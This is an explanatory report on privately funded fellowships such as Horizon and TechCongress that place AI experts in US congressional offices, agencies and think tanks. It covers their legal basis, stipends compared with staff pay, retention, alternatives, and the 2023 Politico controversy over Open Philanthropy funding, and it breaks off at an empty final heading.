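# Privately funded fellowships that place AI experts in the US government

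## What are these fellowships, and who may pay someone to work in government?

Several American nonprofits recruit scientists, engineers and other specialists, teach them the basics of how Washington works, and pay them to spend a year or two in a congressional office or federal agency. The host office doesn't pay them a salary. The two programs best known for supplying people who understand AI are the Horizon Fellowship, which began with money from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and TechCongress, which has placed technologists in Congress since 2016. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has placed scientists in government for about fifty years.

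A fellow works full time in a government office or think tank for a fixed term while an outside organisation pays them a stipend in place of a government salary. The host office is the congressional office, committee, agency or think tank where the fellow works, and its staff direct the work. The arrangement is common on Capitol Hill. A list from the U.S. Senate (2026) includes dozens of outside fellowship and internship programs, run by bodies as different as the American Mathematical Society, the American Veterinary Medical Association and the Marine Corps. AAAS, Horizon and TechCongress are also on the list.

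### From application to desk

The call for Horizon's 2027 class, reproduced in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), set an application deadline of August 30, 2026. Applicants answer written questions, sit interviews, supply references and do a short paid work test. Horizon asks for expertise in a technology but not for policy experience, and it has taken historians, lawyers and doctors as well as engineers. Each applicant chooses the executive branch, Congress or think tank track. Horizon planned to make most of its offers by the end of November.

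Training runs from January to March and ends with a weekend in Washington. The rest is remote and part-time, so new fellows can keep their existing jobs. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and executive director, said in an interview for The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that the training lasts roughly ten weeks. Fellows learn who is involved in policymaking, how the federal government works, and how to write a memo that a busy official will read.

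Matching follows in April and May. Fellows decide which offices to approach, Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews, and the offices choose which fellows they want. Most fellows get more than one offer, and nearly all find a place.

Placements usually start in the summer, most of a year after the application, and Horizon starts paying a full-time salary only then. The first term is twelve months, and a second is possible. Junior fellows, who typically have less than three years of work experience, get six-month terms and can go only to think tanks. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that a fellow may also change hosts between terms, spending one year at a think tank and the next in Congress or an agency. The host directs the work, which may not be closely related to AI. For example, one early fellow helped run the health department's program of free home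 Covid tests and masks.

People who already know government can skip most of this. Horizon also runs an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which places experienced professionals in executive branch offices as quickly as it can.

### How the programs began

As an aide in the House of Representatives, Travis Moore had to deal with a cybersecurity bill and needed someone to explain it. He ended up asking a big technology company. Such a company may well know the subject better than anyone in Congress, but it also has a stake in what the bill says. Moore later founded TechCongress, which gives congressional offices their own technologist to ask.

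TechCongress has placed fellows only in Congress. According to its *Application & Fellowship Resources*, early-career fellows serve eleven months and mid-career fellows thirteen. Fellows spend the first three weeks in orientation, which includes workshops on floor procedure, committee jurisdiction and oversight letters, and visits to universities, civil society groups and technology companies. They spend the next three weeks finding a host office. After that they read bills, meet interested parties and advise the office's permanent staff, and some help organise hearings.

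AAAS started its fellowships in the 1970s. Its fellows come from across the sciences and work in agencies as well as in Congress, generally for a year. When Open Philanthropy announced a technology policy fellowship in 2021, it cited AAAS and TechCongress as successful precedents. It also noted that TechCongress had received seven placement offers for each fellow in 2020, and that a hundred offices had been interested in thirty AAAS congressional fellows in 2019. Those ratios are striking, but an office has little reason not to ask for a fellow whose salary it doesn't pay.

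Open Philanthropy makes grants mainly from the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Much of the money passes through the couple's foundation, Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Washington Examiner, *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*). It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Part of that movement prioritises catastrophic risks from AI.

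In the 2021 call, Open Philanthropy described managing the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology on society as one of its top priorities, and it sought people with an interest or expertise in those effects. Zwetsloot traces the fellowship to a hiring problem. In 2019 he was recruiting for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank that Open Philanthropy also funded, and he kept meeting people who knew the technology well but had never worked in policy. Hiring them was risky, and he had few programs to send them to. Because he had no experience running a nonprofit and no legal entity to house the fellowship, Open Philanthropy incubated it for one cycle while he ran it, independently by his account. In 2022 it became the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a separate nonprofit, with launch grants from Open Philanthropy. The two accounts are compatible,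 since the same fellowship can serve a funder who wants more people in government thinking about long-term risks and a recruiter who wants more people there who understand the technology.

Horizon offers the widest choice of hosts of the three programs because it places fellows in think tanks as well as Congress and the agencies. Its fellowships can last up to two years, longer than a TechCongress term. It covers fewer subjects than AAAS, mostly AI and biotechnology, though one fellow in the early classes worked on space. TechCongress covers more subjects than Horizon but fewer than AAAS, and its range is growing. It took its first fellow in climate technology in 2025 and its first in government innovation in 2026, and for 2027 it hoped to take one or two people from those fields or from science policy.

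These programs are small. TechCongress counts 95 fellows in its history, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service reported more than a hundred fellows and alumni in its 2026 call. Horizon may be growing faster. In its job advertisement *Program Director (Talent)*, it expected to run one or two fellowship rounds in 2026, along with several new programs.

### Why Congress is short of technical staff

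Congress used to employ technical advisers of its own. It created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to study scientific and technical questions for its committees, and closed it in 1995 by ending its funding. The closure only partly explains the gap that fellows fill, although it is the usual explanation. The office wrote long studies, so aides who had to assess a bill within days would still have needed someone nearby to ask.

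The budget of a member's own office explains more. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Salaries and Allowances* (2025), the allowances of representatives and senators have to cover staff, mail, travel between Washington and home, equipment, and other goods and services. A machine learning engineer's salary would therefore come from the same allowance as the salaries of the people who answer constituents' letters. The Committee on House Administration's *Members' Congressional Handbook* (2026) also limits each House member to eighteen permanent employees and four more in categories such as part-time staff and interns, who together have to cover the district as well as Washington. It requires a member who overspends to pay the difference personally.

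The shortage is worse in members' personal offices than on committees because of how work is divided. Aides in a personal office follow every subject on which their member votes, so one aide may handle technology along with several unrelated fields. Committee staff specialise, because a committee has a defined jurisdiction. House committees can also bring in outside knowledge in two ways that personal offices cannot. The Committee on House Administration's *Committees' Congressional Handbook* (2026) allows committees to hire consultants with approval, and to borrow experts from a government department for up to a year, as long as the borrowed staff do not exceed a tenth of the committee's permanent staff ceiling.

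A House office may take on a fellow without counting them toward its limit of eighteen permanent and four additional employees. For a member who wants a technologist but has no vacancy or no money to hire one, a fellowship is almost the only option.

### Which law covers which placement

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay fellows in federal agencies. It does not cover Congress, where each chamber admits fellows under its own rules. Think tanks are private employers and need no special authority to host fellows. Politico wrote in October 2023 that the act also applies to fellows on Capitol Hill, and Fortune (2023) and the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* repeated the mistake.

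The Act provides for temporary assignments to and from a "Federal agency", which U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* (5 U.S.C. 3371) defines to include executive agencies, the military departments and the courts. The definition also names several bodies that serve Congress, among them the Library of Congress, the Congressional Budget Office, the Botanic Garden and the Office of Technology Assessment, which closed three decades ago. It does not name the House, the Senate, their committees or the offices of their members. It does cover "other similar agencies" of the legislative branch that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) finds appropriate, but a senator's office seems too unlike the listed bodies to fit that description. The regulations under the Act, in eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006), repeat the definition without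 adding either chamber.

For an agency placement, the Act works like a loan of staff. The agency first certifies that the nonprofit is eligible, which means that one of its principal functions is providing advisory, research, educational or similar services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. The agency, the nonprofit and the person then sign a written agreement. The assignment can last up to two years and be extended by up to two more. *Assignments to and from States*, in the U.S. Code, treats people from nonprofits and universities the same as people on loan from a state government, and allows two forms of assignment for them. The agency can appoint the person and pay them, or it can take them on detail, in which case the home employer pays them and the agency may reimburse all, part or none of that pay. Someone on detail still counts as an agency employee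 under the main federal conflict-of-interest laws. Agencies don't need OPM's approval to make such an arrangement.

The Act requires the person on loan to have already worked for at least ninety days in a career position with the lending organisation. A professor on leave easily meets this condition. Ben Buchanan, who went from Georgetown University to advise the Biden White House on AI, served under the Act and told the Washington Examiner that Congress had passed it to bring "technical academics into government". But a new Horizon fellow, whose salary begins with the placement, might not qualify on the first day. The most likely solution is for a different organisation to act as the employer. Open Philanthropy allowed for a similar arrangement in 2021, when it said it would pay some fellows directly through a scholarship grant and others through a think tank or partner organisation, depending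 mainly on what the host required.

House Rule XXIV bans unofficial office accounts, meaning private money that tops up what Congress provides. In 1977 a House ethics committee ruled that the ban also covers free labour, because a donated worker is worth as much to an office as a donated salary. It made an exception for fellowships and internships, which allows a nonprofit to pay someone to work in a House office. Under the House Committee on Ethics' *House Ethics Manual* (2022), the program must mainly benefit the participant's education and must not "give undue advantage to special interest groups".

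These programs fit the House ethics manual's definition of a fellow more loosely than their long record in the House might suggest. The manual defines a fellow as a person in an established mid-career education program who continues to draw "the usual compensation" from a sponsoring employer. That describes a company scientist on a year's leave, but hardly an early-career TechCongress fellow with two years of experience or a Horizon fellow who has left an old job. Still, one of the manual's worked examples approves a visiting fellow whose program pays a stipend and health insurance, which is very nearly what Horizon does. The permission for House fellowships is therefore reasonably secure, but it rests on an ethics committee's reading of a House rule, and the House could narrow it without passing a law.

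Senate rules are more direct. Under Rule XLI, in the U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual*, an office may use a person's full-time services for more than ninety days in a year if that person is on the Senate's payroll, works elsewhere in the government, or agrees in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. Fellows qualify through the written agreement. Guidance from the Senate Select Committee on Ethics (2021) describes a fellow as a private-sector employee or the holder of a fellowship from an outside body, such as a foundation. Horizon and TechCongress fellows easily fit that description. The program must again be mainly educational, and the supervising senator decides whether it is.

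The Senate also requires a fellow's supervisor to report who pays the fellow and how much. The public can see the answers, according to the reporting form, the Senate Select Committee on Ethics' *Supervisor's Report on Individuals Who Perform Senate Services* (2025). The House has no similar rule, as the watchdog group POGO has pointed out.

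## Are stipends needed to bring technical people into government?

Stipends are far below what AI companies pay, so they won't attract anyone who is choosing on money alone. They can help a person who would accept a moderate government salary but not a low one. They also fund jobs that the host office may not be able to afford, and the evidence suggests that this matters more.

### How the pay compares

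In 2026, TechCongress paid early-career fellows $73,500 a year and senior fellows, who need at least eight years of work or postgraduate study, $96,720, according to its *Apply to Our Fellowship Programs*. Horizon pays more. Its 2027 call, reproduced by Binghamton University, offers $78,000 to junior fellows, $130,000 to standard fellows and at least $190,000 to senior fellows, a new level that typically requires twelve years' experience. Each Horizon fellow also gets $17,000 in place of benefits.

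The table below compares these stipends with other salaries. The congressional figures are 2025 medians in 2026 dollars, from the Congressional Research Service's *Staff Pay, Selected Positions in House Member Offices, 2001-2025* (2026) and its companion reports. A legislative assistant handles a set of issues for one member, a legislative director runs a member's policy staff, and a professional staff member is a committee's subject specialist. Agency rates for Washington come from OPM's *Salary Table 2026-DCB*, which lists pay by grade, from GS-1 to GS-15.

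OpenAI represents the high end of industry pay. Ellis' *OpenAI OpCo, LLC H1B Salaries* (2026) lists base pay for 411 software engineering positions from the company's applications for skilled-worker visas. The applications cover only foreign workers, but employers must pay these workers at least the going wage, so the figures are a fair guide to OpenAI's base pay.

| Position | Annual base pay | Source |
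|---|---|---|
| TechCongress early-career fellow | $73,500 | TechCongress |
| Horizon junior fellow (think tanks only) | $78,000 | Binghamton University |
| House legislative assistant | $80,110 | Congressional Research Service |
| Senate legislative assistant | $93,124 | Congressional Research Service |
| TechCongress senior fellow | $96,720 | TechCongress |
| Agency employee, GS-13, starting rate | $121,785 | OPM |
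| House legislative director | $122,657 | Congressional Research Service |
| House committee professional staff member | $129,509 | Congressional Research Service |
| Horizon fellow | $130,000 | Binghamton University |
| Senate legislative director | $176,778 | Congressional Research Service |
| Horizon senior fellow | $190,000 or more | Binghamton University |
| Agency employee, GS-15, highest rate | $197,200 | OPM |
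| Legal maximum for House staff | $228,000 | Congressional Research Service |
| OpenAI software engineer, median | $255,000 | Ellis |

An engineer with five years' experience who earns $255,000 a year at OpenAI might want to spend two years working on AI policy in a House member's office. Staying at OpenAI for those two years would pay $510,000 in salary, compared with $260,000 as a Horizon fellow and about $160,000 in a permanent job as a typical legislative assistant. The engineer would therefore give up about $350,000 by taking the permanent job and $250,000 by taking the fellowship, so the stipend closes less than a third of the gap.

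That calculation leaves out stock. OpenAI's stock compensation averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). A few very large grants probably pull that average well above what most engineers get. For someone who did receive $1.5 million in stock, the stipend would close about 3% of the gap.

Anyone who makes this move has already decided to give up most of the money. The stipend may still determine whether they can afford to, since $130,000 might cover a family's costs in Washington where $80,000 would not. But higher pay than a Hill job can't be what draws people to TechCongress, where the same engineer would be an early-career fellow and earn less than the median legislative assistant. The program still fills places in prominent offices. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists 2026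 fellows working on AI for Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner and for the House's select committee on China.

### Could a fellow afford to stay?

In 2023, The Chronicle of Philanthropy asked Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's executive director, whether philanthropy is needed to make government work financially attractive. He answered "to some extent". Horizon wants its fellows to move into public service permanently, and he warned that an overly generous stipend would attract people who wouldn't live on a public salary.

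Most fellows then had a base salary of $105,000, or about $114,000 in 2026 dollars. The new rate of $130,000 is a real increase of about 14%. In 2023 the standard stipend was about 5% below the median pay of a House legislative director, and it is now about 6% above the most recent median. A fellow with no policy experience can therefore earn more in their first year on the Hill than the legislative director who runs the office's policy work.

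A $130,000 stipend passes Zwetsloot's test for fellows who go on to committees or agencies, but it looks too high for those who join members' personal offices, where the shortage of technical staff is worst. A House committee specialist earns almost exactly the same as the stipend, and a GS-13 agency job pays between $121,785 and $158,322. A fellow who became a legislative assistant in a House member's office would take a 38% pay cut, or 30% as a senior legislative assistant.

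The new senior stipend is harder to defend on these terms. The median senior specialist on a House committee earns $174,664. The Senate median is $141,090, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Staff Pay, Selected Positions, FY2001-FY2025* (2026). A senior fellow who took the Senate job would earn at least a quarter less than the stipend. But someone who left a technology company for $190,000 may already have accepted a much larger cut. The first senior fellows don't start until 2027, so nobody knows yet whether they will stay.

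TechCongress stipends are generally no higher than congressional staff pay. Early-career fellows would usually get a raise by joining an office's staff, and senior fellows would earn roughly what a Senate legislative assistant does.

### Pay, a way in, or a job to apply for

Low pay is a problem in Congress, although it has eased for the lowest-paid aides. The share of congressional aides earning less than a living wage fell from 13% in 2020 to 4.6% in 2023, after the House set a minimum salary of $45,000, but Roll Call (2026) still found worries about a brain drain. The pay of a House legislative assistant has risen about 18% since 2016 after inflation. Specialists have done worse over the longer run. Professional staff on committees earned 23% less in the House and 19% less in the Senate in 2025 than in 2006, although the samples are small. These staff hold most of Congress's technical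 knowledge and prepare briefings, which aides in personal offices then adapt to their member's priorities.

Zwetsloot puts more weight on the lack of a route into government. He described Horizon's main role as "cultural", because engineers and government hiring managers come from different professional cultures and often fail to find each other. Several members of Congress see a similar problem in federal agencies. Their bipartisan AI Talent Act would create specialist recruitment teams and let agencies hire based on demonstrated skills (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Reps. Jacobs, Obernolte, Fallon, Brown and Sens. Kim, Husted Lead Bipartisan*, 2025).

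Horizon matches nearly all of its fellows with hosts, which shows that introductions work when the fellow is free to the host. The matching rate doesn't show how many of those hosts would have hired the same person with their own money. Often they have no money for the post, so they couldn't hire even an engineer who knew whom to call and was happy with the pay.

The best evidence comes from fellows who have already worked in Congress. Travis Moore, the founder of TechCongress, told Politico that two-thirds of its fellows would like to stay in Congress but just under a third are able to (Bordelon, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, 2023). More than half of those who wanted to stay therefore had to leave. They knew the work and had contacts in Congress, so lack of access probably doesn't explain why they left. Some may have found the salary too low, but Moore blamed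 tight staff budgets.

An aide to Senator Ron Wyden also told Bordelon that congressional offices were "woefully underfunded and understaffed". The aide saw fellowships as an essential way to recruit specialists under those conditions, and said that more money for permanent experts would reduce the need for fellowships. That seems right. A stipend helps somewhat with pay, and a program's training and introductions help more with access, but the funded post is the hardest part to replace.

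### Do fellows stay, and does it matter?

Horizon reports that over 90% of its alumni moved into full-time roles in policy and government. This isn't directly comparable to Moore's much lower figure, which counts people who remained in Congress. "Policy" can include think tanks, so a junior fellow who spent six months at a think tank and was then hired there would presumably count toward the 90% without ever having worked in government.

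Neither figure shows what the fellows would have done without the program. People who apply for a policy fellowship already want to work in policy, and Horizon selects those who seem likely to continue. Many might have found another way in a year or two later. A better test would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place. If 90% of fellows and 80% of those applicants went on to work in policy, the program would have changed the careers of about one fellow in ten.

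Founders Pledge, which advises donors on where to give, interviewed several current and former Horizon fellows for its outside evaluation, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. All of them said that the program had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service and that they planned to continue. This is weak evidence that Horizon changes careers, because the interviewees were few, they owed their jobs to the program, and there was no comparison group. Founders Pledge still recommended Horizon to donors, but judged it "too early to confidently evaluate" the program's effect on careers.

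Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank, doubts that fellowships can fix the underlying problem, even when the fellows are good. He told Bordelon that most leave Congress within a year or two, so lawmakers can hardly build lasting expertise. A new fellow must learn how a bill moves through Congress and whom to trust, and takes much of that knowledge away when the term ends.

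Zach Graves, who leads the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre technology policy group, agreed that relying on fellows is "suboptimal", but argued that programs like TechCongress and AAAS are a valuable stopgap while committees rebuild their expertise. His group has hosted Horizon fellows, so he has direct experience of the arrangement and has benefited from it.

Kosar and Graves disagree less than they seem to. An office with a bill to assess this month is better off with a temporary expert than with none, and Kosar's objection is compatible with that. But Graves's argument depends on the rebuilding happening. TechCongress placed nearly 100 fellows in its first eight years, according to Bordelon. If just under a third of them stayed, it added perhaps thirty people to a Congress of 535 voting members, and some of those will have left since. They are useful to the offices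 that got them, but that rate is far too slow to restore a legislature's technical staff. Free fellows might make it easier for Congress to put off paying for permanent experts, though Congress was already neglecting to pay for them before these programs existed.

By 2026 Kosar had a more favorable view. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, he said that privately funded technology fellowships are broadly positive, especially when they persuade skilled people to stay in government. But he also asked why Congress relies on outsiders for expertise it could hire directly.

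### What government could do instead

Congress could create permanent technical posts. It has begun to do so at the Government Accountability Office, its auditing agency, where a science and technology team set up in 2019 has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kosar calls the team "better than nothing". Graves estimates that a modern successor to the Office of Technology Assessment would cost about $100 million a year. Placing experts in offices and committees would cost less. Salaries for a hundred technologists at the legal maximum of $228,000 each would total $22.8 million. Even that maximum is below the median base salary of a software engineer at OpenAI, so Congress would still depend on people willing to earn less. Congress could clearly afford these salaries, but the obstacle is political, since voters tend to think it has too many staff already and few members want to argue otherwise.

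In October 2026 Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, advertised for an AI policy fellow. The Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran describes the job as a paid position in his Washington office. Despite the title, Moran is recruiting the fellow directly for his own staff, in addition to an aide who already covers AI among other subjects. According to *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (Irwin, 2026), no other House member appears to have hired a personal staffer to work only on AI, though others may follow.

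Moran's decision shows that a House office can make room on its staff for an AI specialist if the member cares enough. He has unusually strong reasons to hire one. He has introduced a bill on reporting AI incidents and co-sponsored another requiring companies to be able to shut their models down, but he sits on none of the committees whose staff do most of the work on major AI legislation. He was the first of 435 members to make such a hire, in late 2026, which suggests that most offices will keep assigning AI to an aide who also covers several other subjects.

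In December 2025 the Trump administration announced a more ambitious alternative, Tech Force, a plan to bring up to 1,000 technologists into federal agencies for one or two years. The agencies hire and pay them, according to ClearanceJobs (2026), while companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI take part as partners. OPM screens résumés and runs technical assessments before agencies choose whom to hire, so Tech Force provides a hiring route as well as funding.

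Fortune (2025) reported that OPM's director, Scott Kupor, wanted the first Tech Force group at work by the end of March 2026. According to Federal News Network's *OPM releases first round of Tech Force candidates* (2026), OPM was still giving agencies their first lists of candidates that month, for software and data engineering jobs. Tech Force's target of 1,000 people is also high by past standards. LawAI's *US Tech Force* notes that the Biden administration's AI Talent Surge hired around 250 people in a year, though that is still well above the total number of fellows Horizon has had since 2022. Agencies can evidently recruit technical people with public money when an administration makes it a priority, which weakens the case for private stipends in the executive branch.

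Tech Force doesn't help Congress or resolve Kosar's objection. In remarks quoted by MeriTalk, Kupor promoted it as two years of service after which technology companies will be "clamoring for you". Government would pay the salaries and then lose the people, much as it loses fellows.

A cheaper option is to teach the aides Congress already has. The Foundation for American Innovation runs a course for mid-career staff on the Hill and in the administration. Samuel Hammond, its director of AI policy, says aides come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given them no further direction. These aides already have jobs, so no one has to find them a post after the training. The training can teach them which questions to ask a company, but not how to check the answers as well as someone who has built AI systems could.

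Without enough expertise of their own, offices rely on technology companies. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) describes how the ITI Institute, a nonprofit tied to a technology trade association, flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin in May 2026 for three days of tours, dinners and briefings with Google, Nvidia, Dell and others. The aides included senior lawyers from the House subcommittee that oversees AI. Four days after they returned, two members of Congress released a 269-page draft bill that would stop states from passing new AI regulations for three years, something the trade association had lobbied for.

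The timing proves little, because nobody could write a 269-page draft in four days, and the draft would also require large AI developers to undergo outside safety audits twice a year. Still, the trip shows that the companies are ready to explain AI to Congress when it has too few people of its own who can. Aides need to hear from the companies, which know things that nobody else does, but Kosar argues that aides also need someone on hand to tell them what the companies have left out.

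## What did Politico report in 2023, and how did the programs answer?

On October 13, 2023, Politico published Brendan Bordelon's *How a Billionaire-Backed Network of AI Advisers Took Over Washington*. Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through Horizon, then a little-known organization. Critics told him that the fellows belonged to a network that was steering Washington's attention toward the long-term dangers of AI and away from rules that technology companies would like less. On December 3 he published a follow-up article on six AAAS fellows whose program took money directly from AI companies.

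### Where the fellows worked

Senators Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds and Todd Young, both Republicans, were then helping the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, prepare AI legislation. Each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow, who had come to Congress straight from OpenAI, worked for Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who had just proposed requiring companies to get a licence to build advanced AI. Bordelon also found current and former fellows at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, on the House Science Committee and on the Senate Commerce Committee.

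These facts are well documented. Bordelon found several of the placements on Horizon's website, and his figure of nearly $3 million for the first class matches Open Philanthropy's grant record, which lists $2,869,940 and names all fifteen fellows and their hosts. Ten fellows went to think tanks and other nonprofits, three to federal agencies and only two to Congress, one of them in Heinrich's office. The total comes to about $191,000 per fellow, but it also paid for running the program and for grants to some of the hosts.

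Rounds, Young and Blumenthal are not on that list. Their fellows were presumably in the 2023 class, when Horizon was already a separate nonprofit.

Claims about how the fellows affected policy were mostly inference. Placing a fellow in an office that is writing AI rules doesn't show what the fellow worked on, let alone that the fellow moved the senator toward a donor's priorities. The cluster of fellows around Schumer's group doesn't show that anyone planned it, either. Offices choose their fellows, and the offices preparing AI bills in 2023 had the most reason to want someone who understood AI. A donor hoping to influence those bills would have wanted the same placements, so the pattern fits both explanations.

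### The conflict of interest

Tim Stretton, who directs congressional oversight work at the watchdog group POGO, told Politico that fellows should not work on issues where the organisation funding them has specific policy interests. He said they also should not draft legislation or educate lawmakers on subjects where their backers might gain. He described the Horizon fellows as staff the AI industry had inserted into Congress.

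Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker, not an AI company, so calling it "industry" depends on its connections to AI companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit. Bordelon also described investments, board seats and a marriage that linked its leaders and funders to AI companies, especially Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, who had been Open Philanthropy's program officer for the original fellowship, held one of the board seats. The Daily Caller News Foundation added that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had led a funding round for Asana, the software company Dustin Moskovitz co-founded.

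Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that Horizon was a separate organisation. He said Open Philanthropy had taken no active part in choosing fellows, training them or finding them hosts, even while Horizon's founders were still running the fellowship as consultants. Zwetsloot said the program did not exist to pursue particular policy goals.

Zwetsloot gave a fuller answer to The Chronicle of Philanthropy at the end of November. He said the relationship with Open Philanthropy had been "really hands-off" from the beginning, that fellows and their hosts decided what to work on, and that Horizon would refuse money from a donor who wanted a specific policy outcome. Asked about fellows who came from large AI companies, he replied that some former employees are quite critical of those companies because of what they saw there. Zwetsloot had himself contracted for OpenAI for a few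 months before going into policy.

The claim of distance is weaker for the early fellowship than for the later Horizon program. Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, the call for placements starting in 2023, made a second term depend on agreement between the fellow, the host and Open Philanthropy. Zwetsloot's team may have handled those decisions in practice, but the written terms gave the funder a say in whether a fellow stayed another year. The call also listed "drafting legislation" among congressional fellows' tasks, which Stretton thinks they should avoid.

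Stretton's standard is strict, though. The American Veterinary Medical Association also sponsors fellows in Congress, and it has policy interests in animal health. If its fellows had to avoid that subject, the offices hosting them would lose most of the reason for having a vet. Congress has never barred fellows from working on subjects in which their sponsors have policy interests. The case for doing so in AI is that the stakes are unusually large and that few other people in an office can check what the fellow tells them, although that lack of expertise is also why the office wanted a fellow.

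### The source of the money

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, objected that the arrangement concealed where the money came from. Horizon and Open Philanthropy declined to answer some of Politico's questions about funding, which lends his objection some support.

A grant page lists every fellow in the first class by name and host, which is hard to reconcile with deliberate concealment. Horizon also advertised its 2023 placements on social media that August, two months before the article. There was also an ordinary reason for a separate body. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that the plan had always been an independent nonprofit with several funders, and the Chronicle named two other funders, the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation.

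Skaggs still had a point about what people outside the program could easily see. A lobbyist or another senator's aide who met one of these fellows would have heard the name Horizon, which meant nothing to most people in Washington at the time. They would have had to look up Horizon's funders to find Moskovitz. The Senate's reporting form has the same weakness, because a supervisor can truthfully name Horizon as the payer without naming Horizon's funders.

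### Distant risks, and who got chosen

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thought the network's picture of AI was "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing". She wanted lawmakers to deal with lost privacy, misinformation and weakened copyright. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who helped write the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, complained of a push to make long-term risk the only concern. He asked what the claims about that risk were based on and how likely they were to come true.

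Neither of them needed to show that a fellow had taken orders. If a program selects people who already share its funder's view of AI, they can bring that view to their work even while following their host's instructions exactly. Much therefore depends on how the program chose its fellows.

Horizon and Open Philanthropy both denied selecting for belief in long-term risk, and Zwetsloot said that fellows held a range of views. But the first call for applicants, *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2021, listed "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities" as the first criterion besides seniority. Longtermism is the view that protecting the far future is one of the most important things people can do now. The other criteria were fitness for policy work and some experience relevant to emerging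 technology, which the organisers defined very loosely. They expected to weigh soft skills more heavily than knowledge.

The organisers were just as open in a question-and-answer session that August, *AMA the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*. Asked how the program would differ from TechCongress and AAAS, they replied that participants would have much the same experience, but that they would be especially interested in applicants who shared Open Philanthropy's concern about the long-term effects of AI, biosecurity and a few other fields.

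The wording was softer a year later. For the 2023 placements, Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who were interested in the long-term effects of these technologies or had relevant experience or expertise, so an expert who thought the worries were overblown could qualify. According to another document from 2022, the program would consider people who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in catastrophic risks, and also valued ideological diversity.

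The word "longtermist" describes a moral outlook rather than a field of work, which makes it difficult to read "alignment" charitably, as a wish for people who wanted to work on AI and pandemics instead of, say, farm policy. The denial is therefore believable for Horizon in 2023 and doubtful for the first class. Levine's version may be literally true of both, since he said only that Open Philanthropy had no active role in screening. A funder can let consultants read the applications and still shape the class through the criteria. The choice of forum also mattered, because a call posted where effective altruists talk to each other will attract many of them before anyone reads an application.

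The first fellows' work was more varied than the criteria might suggest. One went to the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group whose concerns are close to Raji's, and the health department's Covid fellow was in the same class. Zwetsloot also told the Chronicle about fellows who worked on auditing AI tools for equity and on technology infrastructure in Africa. He had reason to choose these examples, but the placements are real, and it is hard to see them as part of a campaign about human extinction.

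### Who would a licence have hurt?

The sharpest policy disagreement in the article was over licensing. In September 2023, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had published a framework that would require companies to get a government licence to develop the most advanced AI. Raji argued that only some companies could cope with such a system, so it would entrench the leading firms. Those included OpenAI and Anthropic, which had ties to Open Philanthropy. Venkatasubramanian summed up the network's message to lawmakers as "You should be scared out of your mind, and only I can help you."

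Levine replied that rules aimed at the most powerful models would instead impose costs on companies with vast resources, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Start-ups and independent researchers building less dangerous systems would avoid those costs, Levine argued, and gain an advantage.

Levine and Raji were talking about different start-ups. Levine is right about a small company that builds a medical app on someone else's model, because it would need no licence. Raji's argument applies to a small company that wants to train a model to compete with OpenAI's, which would need a licence and have fewer lawyers and less money to get it. How many firms fall into each group depends on where the government sets the threshold and whether it moves the threshold as powerful models become cheaper to train, which a framework a few pages long could hardly settle.

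There is little evidence that a fellow produced the proposal. Altman had recommended licensing to Blumenthal's subcommittee in a widely reported hearing in May 2023, so the senator didn't need an aide from OpenAI to bring him the idea. Bordelon also reported no Horizon fellow in Hawley's office. Still, it is awkward that someone who had just left OpenAI was working for a senator whose plan OpenAI's chief executive favoured. Blumenthal's office could have avoided the appearance of a conflict by keeping that fellow on other subjects.

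The licensing plan never became law. In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a different bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in a Department of Energy testing program before releasing them. A company that refused could not lawfully deploy its model, so Raji's worry about smaller competitors would apply to this bill too, although it doesn't use the word "licence".

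### How people took the October article

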